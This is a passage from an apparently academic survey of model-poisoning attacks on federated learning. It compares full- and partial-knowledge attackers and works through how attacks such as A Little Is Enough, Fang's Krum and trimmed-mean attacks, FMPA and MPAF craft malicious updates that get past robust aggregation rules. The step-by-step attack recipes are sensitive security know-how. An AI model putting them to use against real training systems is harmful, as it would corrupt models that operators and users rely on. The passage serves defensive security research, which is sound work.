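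Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attacks against three robust rules, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and norm-bounding. Norm-bounding is a low-compute rule that shortens any update above a set length and then averages the updates. At the practical shares of compromised clients, accuracy fell by at most one point under all three rules. With 1 per cent of clients compromised, the loss was still below one point in most settings. They also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent compromised to check whether slow poisoning would add up. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under norm-bounding.

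The evidence that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is weaker. The paper's figures for FEMNIST conflict. The introduction reports a 10-point loss from model poisoning and a 2-point loss from data poisoning, while the results section gives about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. On CIFAR10, 0.01 per cent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so that result cannot come from a fixed set of compromised devices among 1,000 clients. Elsewhere the paper calls a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent significant for a commercial service, and the 9-point loss on Purchase is larger.

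The study's scoring also favours plain averaging, because it uses the best accuracy reached in any round, even if the model collapses later. With three compromised clients among the 34,000, the server picks one of them about once every 227 rounds. That is about twice per 500-round run on average, though in roughly 11 per cent of runs it never happens. A typical run would therefore make progress for a hundred rounds or more and then collapse. The scoring is reasonable if the operator tests every version of the model and keeps the best, but an operator who deployed the final version would have a useless model in about nine runs out of ten.

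The attacker has partial knowledge in all of these experiments, so they cannot show how much full knowledge would have helped. It would probably have helped little, because the attacker so rarely gets to send an update. The experiments are good evidence that an attacker who controls a very small share of the clients does little harm to a large system with a robust aggregation rule, at least with the attacks known at the time.

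### Tests that understate the danger

Some federations are smaller than Gboard. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, accept that poisoning an enormous application is expensive, but consider small and medium-sized ones vulnerable. In a federation of 50 clients, one compromised client is 2 per cent of the total. According to the production study, a lasting break-in is unlikely if the clients are banks or hospitals, because they are professionally maintained and bound by contracts.

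Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that propose defences, and most of the faults they found make the defences look stronger than they are. Almost 40 per cent of the papers test only against naive attacks such as random noise or swapped labels. Close to half give all clients data from the same distribution, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. Many rely on MNIST, a dataset so easy to learn that models trained on it are hard to damage.

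About 40 per cent of the papers exaggerate the danger by using FedSGD, where each client computes a single gradient per round, instead of FedAvg, where each client trains for several steps. FedSGD takes more rounds, which gives the attacker more chances to interfere. In a comparison of the two methods, FedAvg reached higher accuracy with 5 to 20 per cent of the communication that FedSGD needed, and the attack did less damage.

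To show how much the dataset matters, they used Fang and colleagues' method to attack trimmed mean with 20 per cent of clients compromised. Accuracy fell from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent on MNIST, from 82 to 65 on FEMNIST and from 82 to 50 on CIFAR10. Their attacker had data only from the compromised clients. An attacker that controls a fifth of the clients can therefore cut accuracy under a robust rule by 32 points, as on CIFAR10, without seeing any benign client's update. This supports the critics' concern about unrealistic shares of compromised clients, but it is evidence against the view that published attacks look dangerous mainly because they assume full knowledge.

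Khan and colleagues also retested FedRecover, the method for repairing poisoned models, on harder data than its designers had used. On CIFAR10, the repaired model reached 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for a model retrained from scratch. When the attack continued during the repair, the repaired model reached 46 per cent.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up, returns to a full-knowledge attacker. By default, the attacker knows every client's gradients and the aggregation rule, and has only partial knowledge in some cases. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both this paper and the production study, which had ruled out access to all clients' data as impractical. The two choices are compatible because the later paper was meant to expose weak defences and the earlier one to estimate the risk to real services.

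Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) make a similar choice in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. They report the view that strong assumptions about what the attacker knows may have led researchers to overstate the severity of attacks, but then assume, as a worst case, that the attacker has all clients' data.

### Waiting for the slowest client

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that even an attacker who could see the benign updates might not have time to use them.

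In their model of cross-device training, each round lasts a fixed time, and the server leaves out clients that miss the deadline. An attacker who wants every benign update has to wait for the slowest benign client, then compute its own update and upload it. If benign client $i$ finishes at time $t_i$, the attacker needs a further time $c$, and the round closes at $T$, the attack works only if

$$\max_i t_i + c \le T .$$

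Suppose a round lasts ten minutes and the last benign update arrives ten seconds before the end. A full-knowledge attacker then has ten seconds to compute and send its malicious update. The more clients take part, the more likely one is to finish close to the deadline. An attacker that relies on the compromised clients' data can start as soon as it receives the global model.

This objection is sound for an attacker that waits for every benign update, but Chen and colleagues do not measure how often such an attacker would be late. The attacker could also stop waiting earlier. In a round with 40 benign and ten compromised clients and iid data, where honest updates vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the first 30 benign updates to arrive differs from the average of all 40 by about $0.09\sigma$. An estimate from the ten compromised clients' own honest updates is off by about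 $0.35\sigma$. Ignoring the slowest quarter of the benign clients therefore makes the attacker's estimate only slightly less accurate, unless slow devices belong to people with unusual data.

The deadline also matters little in cross-silo learning if the server waits for every client, because the attacker can send its updates last. The delay can also affect the attacker that Chen and colleagues consider realistic, who uses updates from other compromised clients. If these updates come from the current round, the attacker has to wait for the slowest compromised client. In one passage, Chen and colleagues avoid this by limiting the attacker to "historical updates", but elsewhere they do not say which round the updates come from.

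### Reading updates in transit

All of this assumes the attacker can see the benign updates as they travel to the server. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence and tests it against a fully informed attacker, describes two ways this could happen. The clients might send their updates over unencrypted channels, or they might all encrypt them with the same secret key. In the second case, an attacker who controls one client has the key and needs only to record the other clients' traffic.

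Zheng and colleagues concede that a separate key for each client could hide the updates, but they consider managing so many keys difficult and costly. This is not a strong objection, because ordinary web encryption already sets up a new key for each connection automatically. Even without encryption, the attacker would need to listen at a point where all the clients' traffic passes, which is hard when the clients are phones on many different networks.

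Khan and colleagues (2023) also mention attackers who break into communication channels. But an attacker who can alter the traffic could replace the benign updates, which is more power than full-knowledge tests assume. Those tests fit an eavesdropper who can read every client's messages but change only those of the compromised clients.

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, reject interception between a client and the server as impractical, so their attacker cannot do it. The attacker also does not know the aggregation rule. With at most 1 per cent of clients compromised, model poisoning lowered the accuracy of a text-message spam detector by up to 1.52 points, and trimmed mean reduced that drop to 0.09 points. The small share of compromised clients could alone explain these results, so they do not show how much knowing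 the benign updates would have helped the attacker.

A defence can also reveal updates without any interception. In FedReview, the server sends each round's updates to a group of other clients, who check them on their own data and rank them. If some of these reviewers are compromised, the attacker receives individual benign updates from the server. These updates arrive after clients have submitted their own for that round, so the attacker can use them only in later rounds.

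### What secure aggregation hides

Encrypting the connection hides an update from eavesdroppers, but the server can still read it. Secure aggregation also hides it from the server, which learns only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every coordinate. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. If two clients have the values 2 and 5 and agree on the random number 7, they send 9 and −2. Neither number reveals the original value, but they still add up to 7, the sum of 2 and 5.

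Showing the server only the sum of the updates would protect individual benign updates against both a curious server and someone listening on the network. However, it would also prevent the server from using the standard robust rules, unless the cryptographic protocol itself carried them out. Krum needs the distances between individual updates, and trimmed mean needs to sort their values.

With basic secure aggregation, the server can only take a plain average of the updates, so a destructive attacker loses little by not seeing the benign ones.

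Even with secure aggregation, two successive global models reveal the last round's aggregate. An attacker who knows the learning rate and the number of clients can subtract its own updates from that aggregate to get the exact average of the benign ones, one round late.

Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms. Seven support secure aggregation, including four of the nine from industry. Only three of the 14 offer Krum or Bulyan. A platform without secure aggregation can still encrypt its connections, so we cannot infer from these figures how many deployments would let an eavesdropper read updates.

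### What the 2026 experiments measured

Chen and colleagues built a test framework, TFLlib, to compare attacks under "ideal" and "practical" conditions. It covers six datasets of images, text and tables. Of the 100 clients, the attacker controls 1 to 10 per cent, and the server samples ten per round. Attacks that originally used benign clients' updates receive those of other compromised clients instead.

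In the ideal setting, all clients have similar data (except in FEMNIST, which keeps its original division by writer), equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, all three vary between clients. The published results cover backdoor attacks, and the success rate in the preprint is how often the trigger works, averaged over the last tenth of the training rounds. In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets.

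Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others did much worse. On Purchase, one attack worked well at only one share of compromised clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed there, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR10 and both text datasets.

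These experiments show that backdoor attacks become less reliable under less idealized conditions. They do not show how much an attack gains from access to benign updates, because Chen and colleagues change several conditions at once and never compare the same attack with and without that access. Chen and colleagues also omit, as incomplete, their results for untargeted attacks, including Min-Max, the attack they cite as an example of the unrealistic assumption.

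The server in these tests uses plain averaging with no defence, because Chen and colleagues want to match what most platforms run. That is reasonable for studying those platforms, but it removes an attacker's main reason to know the benign updates, which is to get past a filter. Comparing full and partial knowledge under plain averaging would therefore reveal little about Krum or trimmed mean.

In an extreme example from Zheng and colleagues, the Min-Max attacker knew every benign update and clients trained for five passes over their data per round. The attack did little harm even though the server had no defence. When Min-Max uses the inverse unit vector as its direction, it has the same form as the inner-product attack and sends $-\lambda\bar u$, with $\lambda$ as large as its distance limit allows.

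On Purchase, $\lambda$ varied between −1 and 2 during training, but Zheng and colleagues found that the attack was effective only when $\lambda$ exceeded 2. If a fifth of the sampled clients are malicious, the server's average is $(0.8-0.2\lambda)\,\bar u$. At $\lambda=2$ this is $0.4\,\bar u$, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Min-Max limits $\lambda$ to avoid detection, which is pointless when the server accepts every update. When Zheng and colleagues increased $\lambda$ enough, accuracy fell substantially.

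### Two probability calculations

Chen and colleagues also argue that attackers would take part less often than many tests assume, because the server picks clients at random. They give two calculations for a system in which the server samples ten of 100 clients per round.

In the first, an attacker wants a 99 per cent chance of having at least four of its clients in a round. Chen and colleagues calculate that it would have to compromise at least 71 of the 100 clients. This is correct if the server draws ten times and can pick the same client more than once. If it picks ten different clients, the attacker needs 69, which hardly changes the conclusion.

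However, the requirement is very strict. Four malicious updates out of ten is just beyond what Krum's guarantee covers, and an attacker could benefit even if it exceeded that limit only occasionally. With 20 of the 100 clients compromised, the server would pick four or more of them in about 11 per cent of rounds.

The second calculation concerns attacks that last for five consecutive rounds. Each client has a 10 per cent chance of selection in a round, so Chen and colleagues put the probability of such an attack at $0.1^5$, or 0.001 per cent, and call it "almost impossible". But this is the probability that the server picks one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round, and it can be a different one each time.

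With ten of the 100 clients compromised, the largest share in their own experiments, the probability that the server picks at least one in a given round is

$$1-\binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.67 .$$

The probability that this happens in five given consecutive rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13 per cent, which is more than 13,000 times their figure. Chen and colleagues train their CIFAR10 model for 2,000 rounds, so an attacker with ten clients would get many such runs. Even an attacker with one compromised client could expect to take part in about 200 of those rounds.

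## The case that a few compromised clients reveal enough

An attacker who cannot read the benign updates may still be able to estimate their average and spread from the honest updates its own clients compute. With iid data, these updates are a random sample from the same population as the benign ones. On this view, partial knowledge is almost as useful as full knowledge and far easier to get.

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) present what they call the first attack on distributed learning that does not need the other participants' data. They point out that the standard defences assume iid data, because a server can only recognise outliers if honest participants roughly agree. The attacker relies on the same assumption to work out what honest participants are sending. They studied distributed training, where an operator splits one dataset among many machines. They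 note that clients in federated learning have private data from different distributions, which breaks the assumption.

### Shifting every coordinate a little

Earlier attacks sent vectors far from the honest average. The attacker in *A Little Is Enough* makes a small change to every parameter instead. For each coordinate $j$, it computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the compromised clients' honest values, and all its clients then send

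$$u_{\text{mal},j} = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j .$$

This is the general attack with the inverse standard deviation as its direction and $z$ as its scale. The first version of the paper adds $z\sigma_j$ instead of subtracting it, which doesn't change the choice of $z$ because the normal distribution is symmetric.

To choose $z$, Baruch and colleagues ask how far the malicious value can be from the mean and still be the median of all $n$ values. A majority is $\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor$ clients, and the attacker already has $m$ of them, so it needs

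$$s = \lfloor n/2+1\rfloor - m$$

honest clients whose values lie even further out than its own. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the largest suitable shift is

$$z^{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n-m-s}{n-m}\right\}.$$

With 50 clients, 10 of them compromised, a majority is 26, so $s=16$. The fraction is $(50-10-16)/40=0.6$, and $z^{\max}$ is about 0.25. When the server sorts the 50 values, 24 honest values come first, then the 10 malicious ones, then the other 16 honest ones. The 25th and 26th values, which determine the median, are both malicious.

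*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula above. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* uses $(n-s)/n$, which gives 0.47 for the same 50 clients. That is too large, because only about 13 of the 40 honest values lie beyond 0.47 standard deviations. Adding the ten malicious values makes 23, three short of a majority. The example in *A Little Is Enough* has 24 compromised workers out of 50 and gets 1.75, while the corrected formula gives 1.43.

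The attacker also has to know $n$, the total number of clients. However, *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) includes an attacker who does not know how many benign clients there are. If an attacker with ten clients believed there were 30 in total when there were actually 50, it would choose a $z$ of 0.52, about twice the right value.

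### Why the experiments used a larger shift

A malicious value can influence a trimmed mean without being the median. Suppose the 40 honest values closely follow a normal distribution and the server drops the ten highest and ten lowest of the 50 values. If the attacker shifts its ten values by 0.25 standard deviations, the server keeps all ten, but they move the trimmed mean by only 0.08. If it shifts them by a full standard deviation, the server drops about four of them, and the trimmed mean moves by 0.31. If it places them beyond every honest value, the server drops all ten along with ten honest values from the other end, and the trimmed mean moves by 0.42.

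An attacker who knows that the server uses trimmed mean should therefore ignore the formula and submit extreme updates. But an attacker who uses a moderate shift does not need to know the server's rule. Krum would reject an extreme update but tends to accept one that differs only slightly from the average in each coordinate. Bulyan combines Krum and trimmed mean. Baruch and colleagues used the same malicious values against all three rules.

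In their experiments, they set $z$ well above the value given by the formula. On CIFAR10, with 51 workers and a fifth of them compromised, they used $z=1$, although the corrected formula allows about 0.28. Relative to the 59.6 per cent the model reached without an attack, accuracy fell by 66 per cent under Krum, 52 per cent under Bulyan and 45 per cent under trimmed mean. It fell by 28 per cent under a plain average, because the honest majority dilutes the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a defence, reports that a $z$ computed from the number of clients was ineffective in a cross-silo setting, and uses a value slightly above 1 instead.

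In the experiments in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the attacker received only the compromised workers' private data. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the paper did not say whether the attacker was omniscient, and wrote that if it was, nothing in the paper supported the claim that compromised workers' data are enough.

Later papers often run the attack with more knowledge than that. Özfatura and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker and describe this as in line with *A Little Is Enough*. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) gives the attacker all clients' data and takes the mean and standard deviation from the honest clients. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, groups the attack with others that eavesdrop on benign updates. Such tests show how much damage the shift can do, but they don't show that an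 attacker can estimate it from its own clients.

### Two versions of the attack on Krum

Fang and colleagues designed a full-knowledge and a partial-knowledge version of each attack, and comparing the two shows what the attacker has to estimate. In both versions, the attacker knows the aggregation rule and tries to push each parameter as far as possible against the direction it would have moved without an attack.

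With full knowledge, the attack on Krum has four steps.

1. The attacker runs the server's rule on all the honest updates, including those its own clients would have sent. For each parameter it records the direction of change $s_j$, which is $+1$ for an increase and $-1$ for a decrease.
2. It considers updates of the form $-\lambda \mathbf{s}$, which move every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. The starting point is the global model the client received. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from the model that Krum would have selected, but found that less effective.
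3. It runs Krum on $m$ copies of this update together with the $n-m$ benign ones. Starting from an upper limit calculated from the distances between benign models, it halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the malicious update.
4. One compromised client sends the result, and the others send random vectors very close to it, so that they support it without being identical.

With partial knowledge, the attacker cannot carry out the first or third step, so it approximates both using the honest updates of its own $m$ clients. For the first, it averages these updates and takes the sign of each coordinate as an estimate of $s_j$. For the third, it treats them as the benign updates and runs Krum on them and a single malicious update. With 20 compromised clients out of 100, it therefore simulates a server that receives 21 updates.

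In this small simulation, a single malicious update may have too few close neighbors for Krum to select it. If $\lambda$ drops below $10^{-5} $ before Krum selects the update, the attacker adds a second copy and searches again, then a third, and so on until Krum selects one. The real server will receive 20 nearly identical malicious updates, so a $\lambda$ found with only one or two copies is probably smaller than the largest value Krum would have accepted.

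### Two versions of the attack on trimmed mean

Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, so the attacker needs to know only which direction each parameter would move without the attack and its highest or lowest benign value. With full knowledge, all the compromised clients send values above the highest benign one if the parameter would have decreased, and below the lowest if it would have increased. Fang and colleagues show that no other choice moves the parameter further in the wrong direction. Any value beyond the extreme works equally well, but Fang and colleagues choose values fairly close to it so that the malicious updates do not stand out.

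With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates the direction as before, but replaces the highest and lowest benign values with ranges based on the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its own clients' honest values. It sends numbers between $\mu_j+3\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j+4\sigma_j$ to push the parameter up, or between $\mu_j-4\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j-3\sigma_j$ to push it down. For example, if three compromised clients have honest values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a parameter that seems to be increasing, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so they send numbers between −0.7 and −0.4.

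| What the attacker needs | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each parameter | The rule's output on all honest updates | Average of compromised clients' honest updates |
| Updates that Krum compares with the malicious one | The benign updates | Compromised clients' honest updates |
| Malicious copies in the simulated Krum | All $m$ | One, then more if the search fails |
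| Highest or lowest benign value, for trimmed mean | The actual value | Three to four standard deviations from the estimated mean |

The last substitution weakens the attack only slightly. Assuming 80 benign clients and an exact mean and standard deviation, Fang and colleagues put the probability that a malicious value is beyond all the benign ones at between 0.898 and 0.998. If the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation from 20 clients, the expected number of benign values beyond the three-standard-deviation mark rises from about 0.1 to about 0.35. When a benign value does fall beyond that mark, the server drops it instead of a malicious value that is nearly as extreme, so the trimmed mean barely changes.

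Errors in the estimated direction matter more. If a parameter's true average change is half a standard deviation from zero, an average over 20 iid clients has the wrong sign only about 1 per cent of the time. If the true average is a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, the sign is wrong about a third of the time. In those cases the attacker pushes the parameter in the direction it was already moving. This may be why, in Fang and colleagues' experiments, the partial-knowledge attack on trimmed mean sometimes did much less damage than the full-knowledge one. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* avoids the problem by shifting every coordinate by a multiple of its standard deviation, without estimating which way it is moving.

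### How many honest updates are enough

Baruch and colleagues say that the attacker must control a "representative portion" of the workers, and the NeurIPS reviewer asked what that means. For iid data, a short calculation gives an answer. It is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

Suppose each honest update equals the true average $g$ plus noise that is independent between clients and has variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates (here $s$ is a standard deviation, not the number of supporters in the earlier formula). The attacker averages $k$ honest updates from compromised clients and shifts each coordinate of the average up or down by $z s$. The attacker wants the result to be as close to the benign updates as they are to each other, which is the condition in the Min-Max attack. According to *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), *A Little Is Enough* fixes $z$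 in advance, while later attacks look for the largest $z$ that satisfies a distance limit in each round.

Two benign updates have independent noise, so the expected squared distance between them is

$$d\,(s^2+s^2) = 2ds^2 .$$

The distance from the malicious update to a benign one has three parts, which are the benign update's own noise, the error in the attacker's average and the deliberate shift:

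$$d\left(s^2+\frac{s^2}{k}+z^2s^2\right).$$

The second expression is no larger than the first if

$$z^2 \le 1-\frac{1}{k}.$$

An attacker with full knowledge averages the benign updates themselves. With 40 of them, the same calculation gives $z^2\le 1+\frac{1}{40}$, or a $z$ of about 1.01. The limit is slightly above 1 because each benign update pulls the average slightly toward itself.

| Honest updates available, $k$ | Largest $z$ |
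|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| All 40 benign updates | 1.01 |

Estimation error uses up part of the distance the attacker is allowed, but the error shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. With ten honest updates, the attacker can achieve 94 per cent of the shift available with full knowledge.

The condition does not include the number of clients in the federation, so whether the compromised clients are "representative" depends on how many there are, not on their share of the federation. Ten compromised clients reveal as much about a million iid clients as about fifty. Critics of full-knowledge tests consider three compromised phones in a population of 34,000 realistic. Even those three would allow a $z$ of 0.82, although they would rarely get to send an update.

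Attackers can satisfy the limit without calculating it. If they compute the standard deviation by dividing by $k$ rather than $k-1$, the estimated variance is on average $1-1/k$ times the true variance, so setting $z=1$ puts them exactly at the limit.

### Checking the calculation against Krum

Krum is more lenient than the Min-Max condition because the compromised clients can send identical updates. With 50 clients, ten of them compromised, Krum adds up the squared distances to the 38 nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, nine of these are copies at distance zero and only 29 are benign. It wins if

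$$29\left(1+\frac1k+z^2\right) \le 38\times 2 ,$$

which allows a $z$ of 1.23 when $k=10$. With full knowledge the limit is 1.28, so seeing the benign updates gains the attacker about 4 per cent.

This is consistent with Baruch and colleagues' finding that Krum failed at $z=1$ with a fifth of the workers compromised. They also found that accuracy under Krum fell by a third when only two or three of the 51 workers (5 per cent) were compromised. A group that small can evidently estimate the honest mean and spread well enough to do damage, at least when the data are iid.

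Their MNIST experiment fits the calculation less well. With 12 of 51 workers compromised, the calculated limit on $z$ is 1.33, yet Krum still selected malicious updates at $z=1.5$. Real updates evidently do not follow the simple noise model exactly, and here the difference favoured the attacker.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes the shift is unrelated to the noise in the attacker's sample. This is reasonable for a shift based on the standard deviation, but not for one that reverses the average. When an attacker subtracts a multiple of its own average, it removes some of the noise along with the signal, which allows a larger shift.

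In the table, a single client ($k=1$) has no room for any shift. But suppose the noise in an honest update is three times as long as $g$. The client could then send −0.8 times its own honest update and still be as close to the benign updates as they are to each other. With ten honest updates, the attacker could send −1.6 times their average, and with all 40 benign updates, −1.7 times their average. A single client is therefore at a real disadvantage but far from harmless, while ten clients again come close to full knowledge.

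A second assumption is that the updates have very many coordinates. The squared distances above are expected values, and the actual ones vary around them. With independent noise in a million coordinates, they typically vary by only about 0.14 per cent, so almost every pair of benign updates is about the same distance apart. If the noise is strongly correlated between coordinates, the distances vary much more, and the attacker needs a better idea of which benign updates are closest together.

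The limit on $z$ is also measured in units of $s$, so it doesn't show whether the shift is large enough to hurt the model. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* requires enough variance between workers' gradients, according to the paper's published abstract. Özfatura and colleagues explain that momentum, where each client sends a running average of its gradients, reduces this variance and leaves less room to hide an attack. If the running average gives the newest gradient a weight of 0.1 and the noise is independent between rounds, the standard deviation falls to about 23 per cent of its original value. The permitted shift shrinks in the same proportion, whether the attacker has full or partial knowledge.

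The compromised clients must also be typical of the others, which they may not be if the data are non-iid. Finally, the attacker must be able to pool its clients' honest updates. Someone who breaks into ten devices can normally do this, but ten attackers acting separately each have $k=1$. Zheng and Li, in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, consider such attackers more realistic for networks of base stations, where each malicious station has only its own traffic data and the global model. *XFED* (2026) similarly assumes that compromised devices never communicate with each other, and also that they do not know the aggregation rule. In both papers, a malicious client has one honest update per round and the global models that the server has sent it so far.

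## The case that past rounds give an attacker enough

Two successive global models reveal the previous round's aggregate, up to a factor of the server's learning rate. Several researchers argue that an attacker who records these aggregates does not need current benign updates. Some of them report that their attacks do more damage than attacks that see every benign update.

### Reversing the last aggregate

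Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, describe the simplest way to use the record. Each fake client sends the last change to the model with its sign reversed and its size increased:

$$u_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda\,(w^t - w^{t-1}).$$

The attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate, because it can choose a large $\lambda$. Cao and Gong reason that successive aggregates are similar, especially when the model has nearly converged. But they found that the attack had little effect under trimmed mean, and suspect that it pushes the model in different directions in different rounds, so the effects cancel out.

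The similarity is doubtful near convergence, when the true gradient is small and much of each aggregate is random variation that changes from round to round. An attacker who reverses the last aggregate may therefore be reversing mostly noise. Past aggregates could still help the attacker estimate where the next benign updates will lie and hide a malicious update near them.

### Predicting the next global model

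Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, use past models in this second way. Their flexible model poisoning attack, FMPA, predicts the next global model with double exponential smoothing, a standard method for forecasting a series with a trend. The attacker keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first smooths the global models and the second smooths the first:

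$$s_t^{(1)} = \alpha w^t + (1-\alpha)s_{t-1}^{(1)}, \qquad s_t^{(2)} = \alpha s_t^{(1)} + (1-\alpha)s_{t-1}^{(2)}.$$

The second average lags behind the first when the parameter is moving, and the gap between them gives the trend. The prediction is

$$\hat w^{t+1} = \frac{2-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,s_t^{(1)} - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,s_t^{(2)},$$

and the reference update is $\hat w^{t+1}-w^t$.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0, rises by 1 in each of four rounds and then falls by 1 per round. Both averages start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the value Zhang and colleagues used to compare reference models.

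| Round $t$ | $w^t$ | $s_t^{(1)}$ | $s_t^{(2)}$ | Predicted $w^{t+1}$ | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.40 | +0.40 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.27 | 2.73 | +0.73 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.58 | 2.19 | 3.89 | +0.89 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 4.96 | +0.96 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.19 | +0.19 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 1.53 | −0.47 | −1 |

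The prediction improves while the trend lasts. After the parameter reverses direction, the predicted change has the wrong sign for two rounds and is only half the right size in the third.

With this $\alpha$, the predicted change is a weighted average of past changes, much like momentum. The latest change has a weight of 40 per cent, the one before it 33 per cent and the one before that 16 per cent. This averaging reduces noise. With 50 iid clients, plain averaging and a steady trend, the prediction differs from the average of the current round's 40 benign updates by about $0.18\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of honest updates. Under these favourable conditions, past rounds can therefore predict the benign average with about half the error of an estimate from ten compromised clients, a fifth of the total. The calculation assumes that earlier rounds were free of poisoning,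 but a successful attack changes the global models from which the attacker makes its next prediction.

FMPA builds its malicious update from the prediction in four steps.

1. Each compromised client trains honestly on its own data. The attacker finds the largest distance $R$ between one of these honest updates and the predicted update.
2. Starting from the predicted model, the attacker trains a malicious model to give wrong answers while changing the parameters as little as possible.
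3. It stops when accuracy on some held-out data from the compromised clients falls to chance level.
4. If the resulting update is further than $R$ from the predicted one, the attacker moves it back to that distance. All compromised clients send the same update.

FMPA takes its reference update from past models, but it needs real data on compromised clients to find the harmful direction and the distance limit, so it is not a history-only attack.

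Zhang and colleagues compared FMPA with six other attacks, each with 20 per cent of clients malicious. They report the loss as a share of the accuracy without an attack. Converted to percentage points, the loss from FMPA on CIFAR10 was about 49 points under trimmed mean and 38 under Krum. Min-Max, which had only the compromised clients' updates, lowered accuracy by about 45 and 17 points. *A Little Is Enough*, which had statistics from all clients' updates, lowered it by 30 and 25. It was the only other attack with full knowledge, and its shift is fixed in advance, so the result is little guide to what a better attack could do with the same information.

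In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the reference used by FMPA, comparing the latest global model, the average of the compromised clients' local models, and the prediction. The latest global model always did poorly. The average had no advantage when there were few malicious clients, while the prediction worked consistently.

They also used the prediction to lower accuracy by a chosen amount, as an attacker might do to make a competitor's service slightly worse without anyone noticing. Under a plain average, the poisoned global model misses the attacker's target by exactly the prediction error, so this is a demanding test. For target drops of 2.5, 5 and 10 points, the actual drop was within half a point of the target each time. Across nine aggregation rules, 22 of the 27 results were within one point.

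### Fake clients that pull towards a random model

An attacker with only fake clients cannot run FMPA, because it has no data. Cao and Gong designed MPAF for this case. The attacker picks a random model $w'$ with the same architecture as the global one, and every fake client sends

$$u_{\text{mal}} = \lambda\,(w' - w^t).$$

A random model's accuracy is close to chance, so pulling the global model towards it should lower the global model's accuracy. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule or the learning rate. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places the attack at the end of a spectrum of attackers that requires the least knowledge and ability.

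Cao and Gong present MPAF partly as a reply to the production study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which considered 0.01 per cent of clients a realistic share to compromise. Fake clients are much cheaper than hijacked phones because one computer can run several emulated Android devices. With 10 per cent fake clients, MPAF lowered accuracy on the Purchase dataset by 32 per cent under trimmed mean. But for an application with a billion installations, 10 per cent means around 100 million fake devices that the server must accept as real.

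### Why attacks planned round by round cancel out

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Yueqi Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured the cancellation that Cao and Gong had suspected. For each malicious client, they counted how many coordinates of its update changed sign from one round to the next. A coordinate that changes sign pushes its parameter in opposite directions in the two rounds, so the second push can undo the first.

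They tested MPAF and Fang and colleagues' attack on MNIST under trimmed mean, and gave Fang's attack access to every benign update. The flipping rate for Fang's attack was around 10 per cent for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors during that time. The rate then rose above 40 per cent and the model recovered. MPAF's rate stayed above 35 per cent throughout.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack shifts a parameter by one unit per round and reverses direction with probability $f$, independently each time. After $T$ rounds, the typical total shift is

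$$\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

With $f=0.4$ and 1,500 rounds, that is about 47 units. An attack that never reversed direction would shift the parameter by 1,500 units if the benign clients' updates did not counteract it.

The two attacks probably reverse direction for different reasons. Fang and colleagues' attacker opposes the direction in which each parameter would have moved in that round, and late in training this direction is largely noise. The more precisely the attacker follows the current benign updates, the more of that noise it copies. MPAF pulls each parameter towards a fixed value, so it has to reverse whenever the parameter overshoots that value.

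### One direction for the whole of training

Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids reversals by choosing a direction once. Before the attack starts, the attacker draws a random vector $s$ in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. In each round, all fake clients send

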